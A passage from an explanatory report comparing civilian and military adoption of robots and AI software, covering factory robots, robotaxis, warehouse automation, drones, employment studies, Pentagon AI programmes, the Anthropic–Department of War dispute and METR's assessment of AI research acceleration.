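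Andreasen (2026), in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, warns American officers against using such differences as an excuse. After living in Kyiv and watching Ukrainians use drones, Andreasen concluded that the US Army would struggle in this kind of war. The Pentagon has set aside $1 billion to buy 200,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to build five million first-person-view drones in 2026 alone (Bidochko, 2026, *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*). In 2026 the US Army also disbanded a 600-person drone battalion that was supposed to apply lessons from Ukraine.

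## What robots have changed in civilian work

In 1961, General Motors put the Unimate robot arm to work in New Jersey, lifting hot metal parts out of a casting machine. That was more than forty years before American soldiers took ground robots into Iraq. About five million robots were working in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed 603,000 that year, up from 254,000 in 2015 (Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

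The strongest evidence against the view that robots change war first is that factories used them first, and used them at scale first. When *Wired for War* came out in 2009, the world's factories already had about a million robots, while the US military had about 12,000 on the ground and 7,000 in the air. Robots changed the work of welders and paint sprayers long before the PackBot changed bomb disposal.

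The five million figure is an estimate by the federation, which represents robot makers, among others, and generally assumes that a robot works for 12 years and then stops. Even if the estimate is much too high, the armed forces of 2009 had far fewer robots. Armed forces have since caught up in numbers, as Ukraine alone expected to build five million first-person-view drones in 2026, but most of those drones work only once and so do less work than the same number of civilian robots.

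### Why factories came early

A factory can arrange the workspace to suit the robot. On a car line, each body stops in the same place, facing the same way, and a robot arm repeats movements that an engineer has stored. Early arms had no cameras and didn't need to recognise objects. They didn't need to detect people either, because a fence kept people away and opening its gate cut the power.

Repetition also spreads a robot's purchase price over many tasks. In a hypothetical example, a $100,000 arm that does one weld a minute for 4,000 hours a year does 2.9 million welds over 12 years, at about 3.5 cents each before electricity and repairs. A robot that has to work out a new movement every time is much harder to build, and its mistakes cost more.

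Unimate's first job involved hot, heavy metal, which fits the argument that robots arrive early where work is dangerous enough. But most later factory robots took over mainly repetitive work, and danger doesn't explain their adoption.

Industrial robots are still concentrated in industries that handle large numbers of identical, rigid parts. China accounted for 354,000 of the 603,000 robots installed worldwide in 2025, and 72 percent of China's went to electronics, cars, and metal and machinery, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States came second with almost 38,500.

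The use of factory robots is growing steadily, but more slowly than the use of ground robots at the front in Ukraine. The world's stock of factory robots took nearly seven years to double, while the monthly number of Ukrainian ground robot missions doubled in under five months. The International Federation of Robotics expects 806,000 factory robots to be installed in 2029, which implies that installations will grow by about 7 percent a year after 2026.

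### Robotaxis

Robotaxis can't be fenced off from the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and in October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities (Hong (2026), *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo counted 14 in September, and the totals differ partly because of whether San José is counted separately from San Francisco. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger (2026)) cites a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 cars.

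In spring 2026 Waymo announced that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as a year earlier (InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). The trip reports that California requires from the company allow a partial check. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. California has a little over half of Waymo's cars. If the others were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 a week, so Waymo's spring figure is believable and probably now too low.

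Waymo's targets are less believable. At the end of 2025, it said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (*2025 year in review*, 2025). By the following autumn it reportedly had about 4,000 cars and wanted 8,000 by the new year, which would mean doubling its fleet in a few months (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*).

The cars drive themselves, but remote staff assisted a stopped car 161,824 times in California between July and September, about once every 206 miles. A Ukrainian ground robot, by comparison, usually needs an operator for the whole trip. The cars had no passenger for nearly 48 percent of their miles that quarter, up from 41 percent in the previous one. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* reports a similar 46 percent between August 2023 and December 2025, and notes that ordinary ride-hailing cars also drive more than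 40 percent of their miles without a fare.

Robots have had to be safe to work among people. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself and had to correct for the many crashes that human drivers never report to the police. The correction is uncertain, but only a very large error in it would eliminate the difference.

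Getting permission also takes time. Waymo asked the state regulator on January 28, 2026 for permission to serve more of California, and received it on August 14 (CPUC (2026)). In August, Waymo provided every paid driverless ride in the state (Road to Autonomy, *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*). Tesla was carrying passengers there under the kind of permit that limousine companies hold. Zoox's rides in San Francisco were free, though it had just begun charging in Las Vegas.

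Robotaxis have changed few drivers' jobs so far. At two trips an hour for 40 hours a week, about 6,000 full-time drivers could provide Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides, and some of those rides would not have happened without Waymo. Uber made 13.5 billion trips in 2025, including deliveries (EVMagz), about 900 times Waymo's 15 million. It is also unclear whether robotaxis are profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though the division also includes other businesses.

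### Warehouse robots

Amazon has more than a million robots and more than 1.5 million employees, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). The robots do routine commercial work, but most only carry things. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, whose low, wheeled machines slide under a set of shelves, lift it and take it to a worker. The worker no longer walks the aisles but still picks out each item by hand.

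The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that only a few thousand of Amazon's robots are arms that can handle goods or parcels. Its figures for Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, show why there are so few. In early 2025 Vulcan passed about 19 percent of requests to people because its software could not plan a way to reach the item, and it succeeded in 90.9 percent of the picks it attempted, so it completed about 73 percent of requests. Each failure also adds time, because another robot may have to carry the shelves to a person. Amazon expected to more than double its number of arms in 2026 but doesn't plan to use Vulcan more widely until 2027.

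Company announcements are a poor guide to which robots will stay in use. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). Amazon had stopped using it by February 2026.

Robots also change the job for the workers who remain, and not always for the better. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026) reports that those with robots had 40 percent fewer serious injuries but 77 percent more minor ones. Walking between shelves had given workers a break from lifting and reaching. When robots bring the shelves to them, they repeat the same movements all day at a pace the machines set. The data are old, and Amazon has since changed its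 equipment, but few studies show so directly how robots change a job without eliminating it.

### Delivery robots and humanoids

Small delivery robots have moved beyond pilot programs, mostly in places with slow traffic. Starship Technologies, which runs six-wheeled robots on university campuses and in some towns, reported about 2,700 robots and nine million deliveries by October 2025. This is still a small part of the delivery business.

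Humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, are at a much earlier stage. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Many went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, so shipments are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do.

Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, was one of the few humanoids in a paying job. It began moving plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia in 2024, and by November 2025 Agility said it had moved 100,000. That is about 200 a day, which one person could probably move in a couple of hours. The numbers have very likely grown since, but a humanoid still has to compete with wheeled machines that do the same work for less money. Its advantage would be in buildings that nobody wants to rearrange for robots.

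### What happened to Singer's drone forecast

In his 2012 Brookings essay, Singer compared the effect of opening American airspace to drones with the internet's effect on desktop computers. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open the airspace to drones by 2015, and he expected police, farms and freight companies to start using them.

The FAA missed the deadline by about a year. In the meantime, it gave companies individual exemptions. Its general rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016. A pilot had to pass a test, fly by day, stay below 400 feet in most cases and keep the drone in sight. Those rules suited photographers, surveyors and roof inspectors. By late 2024, owners had registered nearly 400,000 drones for commercial use.

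Freight drones did badly because a delivery drone is not much use if it has to stay in its pilot's sight. Operators needed special permission to fly farther, and the FAA did not propose general rules for such flights until August 2025. Some companies grew anyway. Wing, another Alphabet company, had made more than a million home deliveries by July 2026 (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Waymo now provides about a million rides every two weeks.

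Police bought drones, but far fewer forces did so than the "as many as 21,000" Singer described as possible customers. In 2020, researchers at Bard College in New York counted at least 1,578 state and local public safety agencies with drones, including fire departments. Most of those agencies flew models from DJI, not versions of the Army's Raven. The number of agencies with drones has grown since.

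Among civilian users, farms have gone furthest in adopting drones. DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, mostly for spraying. Japanese farmers had been spraying from small uncrewed helicopters since around 1990.

Singer was therefore right about who would want drones and roughly right about when the law would change. He was mostly wrong about where the drones would come from, because civilians generally bought machines developed from toys, cameras and farm equipment.

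### Jobs and wages

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, gives the best-known estimate of how factory robots affected employment. They compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its industries. For example, if a fifth of a zone's workers made cars, and car makers added ten robots per thousand workers, the zone's exposure rose by two robots per thousand.

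Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. Something else, such as foreign competition, could lead an industry both to buy robots and to cut jobs, so they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict robot adoption in America.

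The national figures depend partly on a model. Comparing places can show that Detroit did worse than a town without factories, but not directly whether cheaper cars created jobs elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate that gain, and including it roughly halved the effect they had measured locally.

Germany had more robots per worker than the US, but its total employment did not fall as a result. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied the years from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). They found that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Most existing workers kept a job with the same employer, often doing different tasks. Manufacturing employment fell mainly because factories hired fewer young people. Strong unions and works councils may explain some of the difference from the US.

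Studies of individual firms often find even better results for employment. *Robots and Firms* (Michael Koch and colleagues, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 percent. But a firm with robots may grow by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose three firms employ 100 people each. If one buys robots and grows to 110 while the other two shrink to 92 each, the industry employs 294 people, six fewer than before.

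Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* (2020) that French firms that adopted robots grew, but their competitors shrank by more. In an industry where adopters accounted for 20 percentage points more of the work, employment fell by about 3.2 percent. The Spanish result is therefore compatible with robots reducing jobs overall.

None of these effects is large for a whole economy. If every robot American factories installed in 2025 were an addition, and each eliminated 3.3 jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, the loss would be about 127,000 jobs, less than 0.1 percent of American employment. Many of the new robots replaced old ones, however. The same robots could still matter a great deal to a town that depends on one factory.

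Amazon could turn out to be a bigger case. Internal documents obtained by the New York Times projected that automation would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033, according to JawaPos' *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026). These plans could change quickly, as they did with Blue Jay. They resemble the German pattern, in which robots mostly reduced new hiring. Such losses are easy to miss because nobody is laid off. Amazon replies that its most automated sites need 30 percent more maintenance and engineering staff, but that increase applies to a much smaller group of workers.

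### Which robots came first to whom

Dates of first regular use give neither side a clean win.

| Kind of robot | First regular users | When | What guided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Car makers | 1961 | Stored movements |
| Reconnaissance drone | US Air Force | 1960s | Preset route or remote control |
| Bomb-disposal robot | British Army | 1972 | Remote control |
| Crop-spraying drone | Japanese farmers | Around 1990 | Remote control |
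| Warehouse carrier | Retailers | 2000s | Software |
| Camera quadcopter | Hobbyists | Around 2010 | Remote control |
| Robotaxi | City passengers | 2020 | Software, with some human help |
| Front-line supply robot | Armies in Ukraine | 2020s | Remote control |

Civilians tended to use robots first where someone could control the surroundings, as in a factory or warehouse, or where a mistake would do little harm, such as when flying over a rice field. Armies used them first in hostile surroundings, where losing a machine was much better than losing a person. They dealt with the difficult terrain by having a person steer.

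Robotaxis are the exception, because they work on city streets, where conditions are not controlled and mistakes are dangerous. Waymo needed more than a decade and billions of dollars to make them work there, and an army at war would probably not have waited that long. As a result, civilians are well ahead in autonomous driving. When a Ukrainian unit reported in November 2026 that its robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres, Waymo's customers were taking more than half a million driverless rides a week.

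## Who used AI software first, offices or armed forces?

Armies took up robots early mainly because losing a machine is better than losing a soldier. That reason is much weaker for AI software on an ordinary computer, since most of the people who would use it already work at a desk. Software also doesn't have to travel over rough ground, and a company can give the same program to a million people within weeks. So offices may have started using AI software before armed forces did, the reverse of the order for robots.

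### Military money, then a civilian breakthrough

Armed forces paid for much of the early research. The Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, supported the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. But one of the few working programs discussed there, the Logic Theorist, came from RAND, a research institute funded mainly by US Air Force contracts. The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. From 1963 DARPA, then called ARPA, supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and for years MIT's alone received about $3 million annually.

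Companies were quick to use the results of AI research. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, a program of hand-written rules that checked customers' orders and chose the parts for each machine. By the late 1990s American banks were reading millions of cheques a day with a neural network from AT&T's laboratories. The best-known early military example, a planning program called DART, helped the US schedule transport for the Gulf War of 1991. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI, though the agency had an interest in saying so.

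Civilians contributed more than armed forces to the current kind of AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest, after training it on two graphics cards meant for video games. It got 15.3 percent of the images wrong, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Hinton had moved to Canada in the 1980s partly because he didn't want to depend on American military money. Google bought the group's small company within months, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022.

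### Project Maven and the targets in Gaza

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, the first contractor, let the contract expire after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor. Maven now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, points out possible targets and gives commanders options for dealing with them.

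Project Maven spread slowly at first. Seven years after it began, a new contract was to extend it to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Antena 3's *Pentagonul va folosi sistemul de inteligenţă artificială al Palantir*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the contract's maximum value rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025. By September 2026 Maven had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

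The most striking evidence that Maven changed people's work comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. An Army corps that used Maven in exercises told her that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Few civilian offices could match even a tenth of that saving. But the corps was comparing an exercise with a war, and it had championed the software.

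The 2026 war with Iran provides limited evidence of how much Maven helped. After three weeks, the US was striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Newsmax cites. Maven probably helped, but a large air force with a long list of targets could have kept up a high rate without it. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on how well the software had performed.

Israel was using software to recommend targets before ChatGPT existed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six intelligence officers, said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a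 name, even though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

If the officers are right, Lavender sped up the work and took over much of the judging from analysts, who had once built each case themselves and now mostly approved the software's. Lavender reportedly gave each person a score from 1 to 100, much as lenders had been scoring borrowers by computer for decades.

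### The Pentagon gets a chatbot

The Pentagon gave its whole workforce a commercial chatbot three years after the public got one. In 2025 it awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $800 million in total (BGR, *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*). On December 9, 2025, it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that at first offered only Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

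The figures below come from officials and count people who have used generative AI at least once. The first covers the Pentagon's own earlier chatbots, and the rest cover GenAI.mil.

| Date | Users | Share of about 3 million personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 80,000 | 3% |
| Early 2026 | 1.1 million | 37% |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | 43% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | 50% |
| September 2026 | 1.7 million | 57% |

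About 500,000 people use GenAI.mil almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number. The two numbers can't both be right if they count the same people, and the lower one matches what the department had announced in August.

Civilian workers took up AI software well before the armed forces did. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in late 2024 and found that 23 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. A few months later, only 3 percent of the Pentagon's people were using it at all. That figure probably leaves out soldiers who used a public chatbot on their own phones, but there would have to be a great many of them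 to close the gap.

Military bureaucracy shouldn't be blamed for all of the delay, because banks also have secrets to protect. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in early 2023, then gave about 60,000 employees its own assistant by August 2024, still more than a year before GenAI.mil. The Pentagon then caught up far faster than the theory of late military adoption would suggest, at least in the number of people with access.

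The armed forces use AI software mostly for office work. BGR reports that early users praised GenAI.mil for memos, slides and award recommendations, though some doubted that it could do much more. Hale (2026) describes another office use in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an AI agent that soldiers and engineers built at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. The team that built the agent reported that saving, and nobody has published an average across many tasks.

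In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The office runs the same programmes as before, and the new name is not evidence that anyone has built the ultraintelligent machine I. J. Good described.

### Who decides what the software may do?

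A military that buys AI from civilian companies also has to agree with them on how it may use the software. The Trump administration, which calls the Defense Department the Department of War, wanted no limits beyond the law. In a January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

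Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the Department of War's use of its model, Claude, which was already helping the department with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In a statement on February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). It also would not allow its use in weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved, because he thought current AI was too unreliable. He said neither restriction had held up the military's use of Claude so far, and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

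The department saw the restrictions as interference in those decisions. A Pentagon official said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting lawful use of a critical tool (Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*). The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Emil Michael, the under secretary for technology, said the company's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons (The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only work on the department's own contracts and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

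OpenAI signed an agreement during the dispute and said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. Yet the contract language it published allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the company's limits are still easier to enforce than Anthropic's because its models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards and staff. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

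The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second, made under a different law, by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble but considered them irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

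The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Amodei had listed only the two exceptions.

The dispute also shows that the military is now a minor customer for these companies. The Pentagon deal was worth about $200 million a year to Anthropic, or about 1.4 percent of its $14 billion annual revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row*. In 1960, defence buyers took about 48 percent of American semiconductor sales, according to John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), and Ruttan's estimate is higher. A buyer that large could do a lot to shape what the industry made, whereas the Pentagon now has to rely on legal pressure and rival suppliers.

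### What AI has done to office work

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides good evidence that AI changes how people work. It studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant months before others. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced resolved about 30 percent more. The staggered introduction makes it fairly convincing that the assistant caused these gains. But the study measures output at only one company, and an employer whose agents get faster may hire fewer of them or answer more calls.

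Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide had grown for more than a decade until December 2023 and had since fallen 5.3 percent. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, so AI may be a cause. Without a comparison group, though, the data can't rule out other causes, such as customers moving to websites and apps. Half of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

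The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI only as a possible cause.

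The size of such a gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that the trend starts from 60 million white-collar jobs and runs for seven years. If the assumed growth rate is 0.3 percentage points a year too high, analysts will count about 1.3 million missing jobs that would never have existed. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had reorganised around it. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people in the pandemic.

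Studies of entry-level hiring deal with some of these problems. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records of millions of American workers. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations didn't fall in this way. The study compares jobs within the same firm, so a firm-wide shock, such as higher interest rates, can't easily explain the result. A shock that hits only young programmers could explain it, though the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies.

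*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, compares firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. It covers 285,000 American firms and counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to bring generative AI into the business. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 8 percent relative to other firms within a year and a half, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing. But firms that already planned to hire fewer juniors may have been more likely to adopt AI.

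Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on either. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents became capable, and a survey of people who already have jobs is poorly suited to detecting a fall in hiring.

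AI has therefore changed the way many office workers do their jobs, and it has probably made it harder for young people to get some of those jobs. Nobody has yet shown how much of the missing 1.5 million is due to AI.

### Could secrecy hide an earlier military lead?

Armed forces may have used AI long before anyone outside knew, and some of those uses may well still be secret. Intelligence agencies have kept other technologies secret for years. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published it, and the agency didn't reveal this until 1997. In 2015 The Intercept reported, using documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that since the mid-2000s the US National Security Agency had been developing software to search phone calls for spoken keywords.

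A hidden military lead in language models is much less likely. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In June the president ordered agencies to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). Neither order would make much sense if the Pentagon had something better. A small team at an intelligence agency might still have its own special tool, but training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

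Much more about how armed forces use the software is secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the department had given Congress almost no details of its contracts with the eight companies, and had offered only the number of users and their prompts as evidence of success (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Without better information, outsiders can't check whether Maven does the work of thousands of targeting staff.

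### A verdict on each sense of "first"

Armed forces were the first to fund AI research on a large scale, but civilian laboratories, using civilian money, produced the 2012 breakthrough and the language models that followed.

Civilians have more often been the first to use AI software. XCON, a civilian program, was choosing computer parts 11 years before DART, a military one, was scheduling transport. The public also had ChatGPT before the Pentagon had any chatbot of its own. Armed forces were first to use AI to find targets, since no civilian does that job. Military secrecy makes this conclusion less certain than the next one.

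Civilians used AI software on a large scale before armed forces did. The Pentagon's Maven system had thousands of users when ChatGPT had well over 100 million, and the Pentagon's workforce began using generative AI in large numbers only in 2026.

Office work also changed first, if we count the people whose daily work changed. The call-centre agents in Brynjolfsson's study were already using an AI assistant in 2021, and most soldiers who now use a chatbot use it for the same paperwork as civilians. Military targeting cells are a possible exception, because the work of their few hundred or few thousand specialists may have changed more than any office worker's.

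## Are AI research and the economy speeding up?

An intelligence explosion would start inside the companies that build AI, and outsiders usually know only what those companies choose to publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, work at the company for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied unpublished data on training, computing power and test scores.

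### Anthropic at twice its old pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show that the result depends a good deal on the method.

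| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR could not determine why the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look bigger than it is, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

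METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and that help multiplies the pace by about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has since said that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations and that many recent gains came from better algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). That supports METR's view, though the size of a training run doesn't show how much computing power went into the experiments before it.

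In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. AI could make some work 12 times faster while research as a whole went only twice as fast. This would happen if AI sped up 55 percent of the work by that much and left the rest unchanged.

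The largest problem is that outsiders can't check the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said publicly that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

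The estimate surprised people who follow the question closely. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely and a doubling plausible.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence later in November. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a 2026 model, all measured on OpenAI's own code. Assuming natural logarithms, these models typically gave the correct next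 token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI listed. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. One would ordinarily expect the decline to slow, since each further cut in loss tends to need more computing power than the one before.

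But the slow period was mostly a stall. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08 over about a year, roughly half the 2026 rate. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was almost no further drop until GPT-5.3. So 2026 looks seven times faster than an average that includes nearly three flat years, but perhaps twice as fast as the last period when pretraining was going well.

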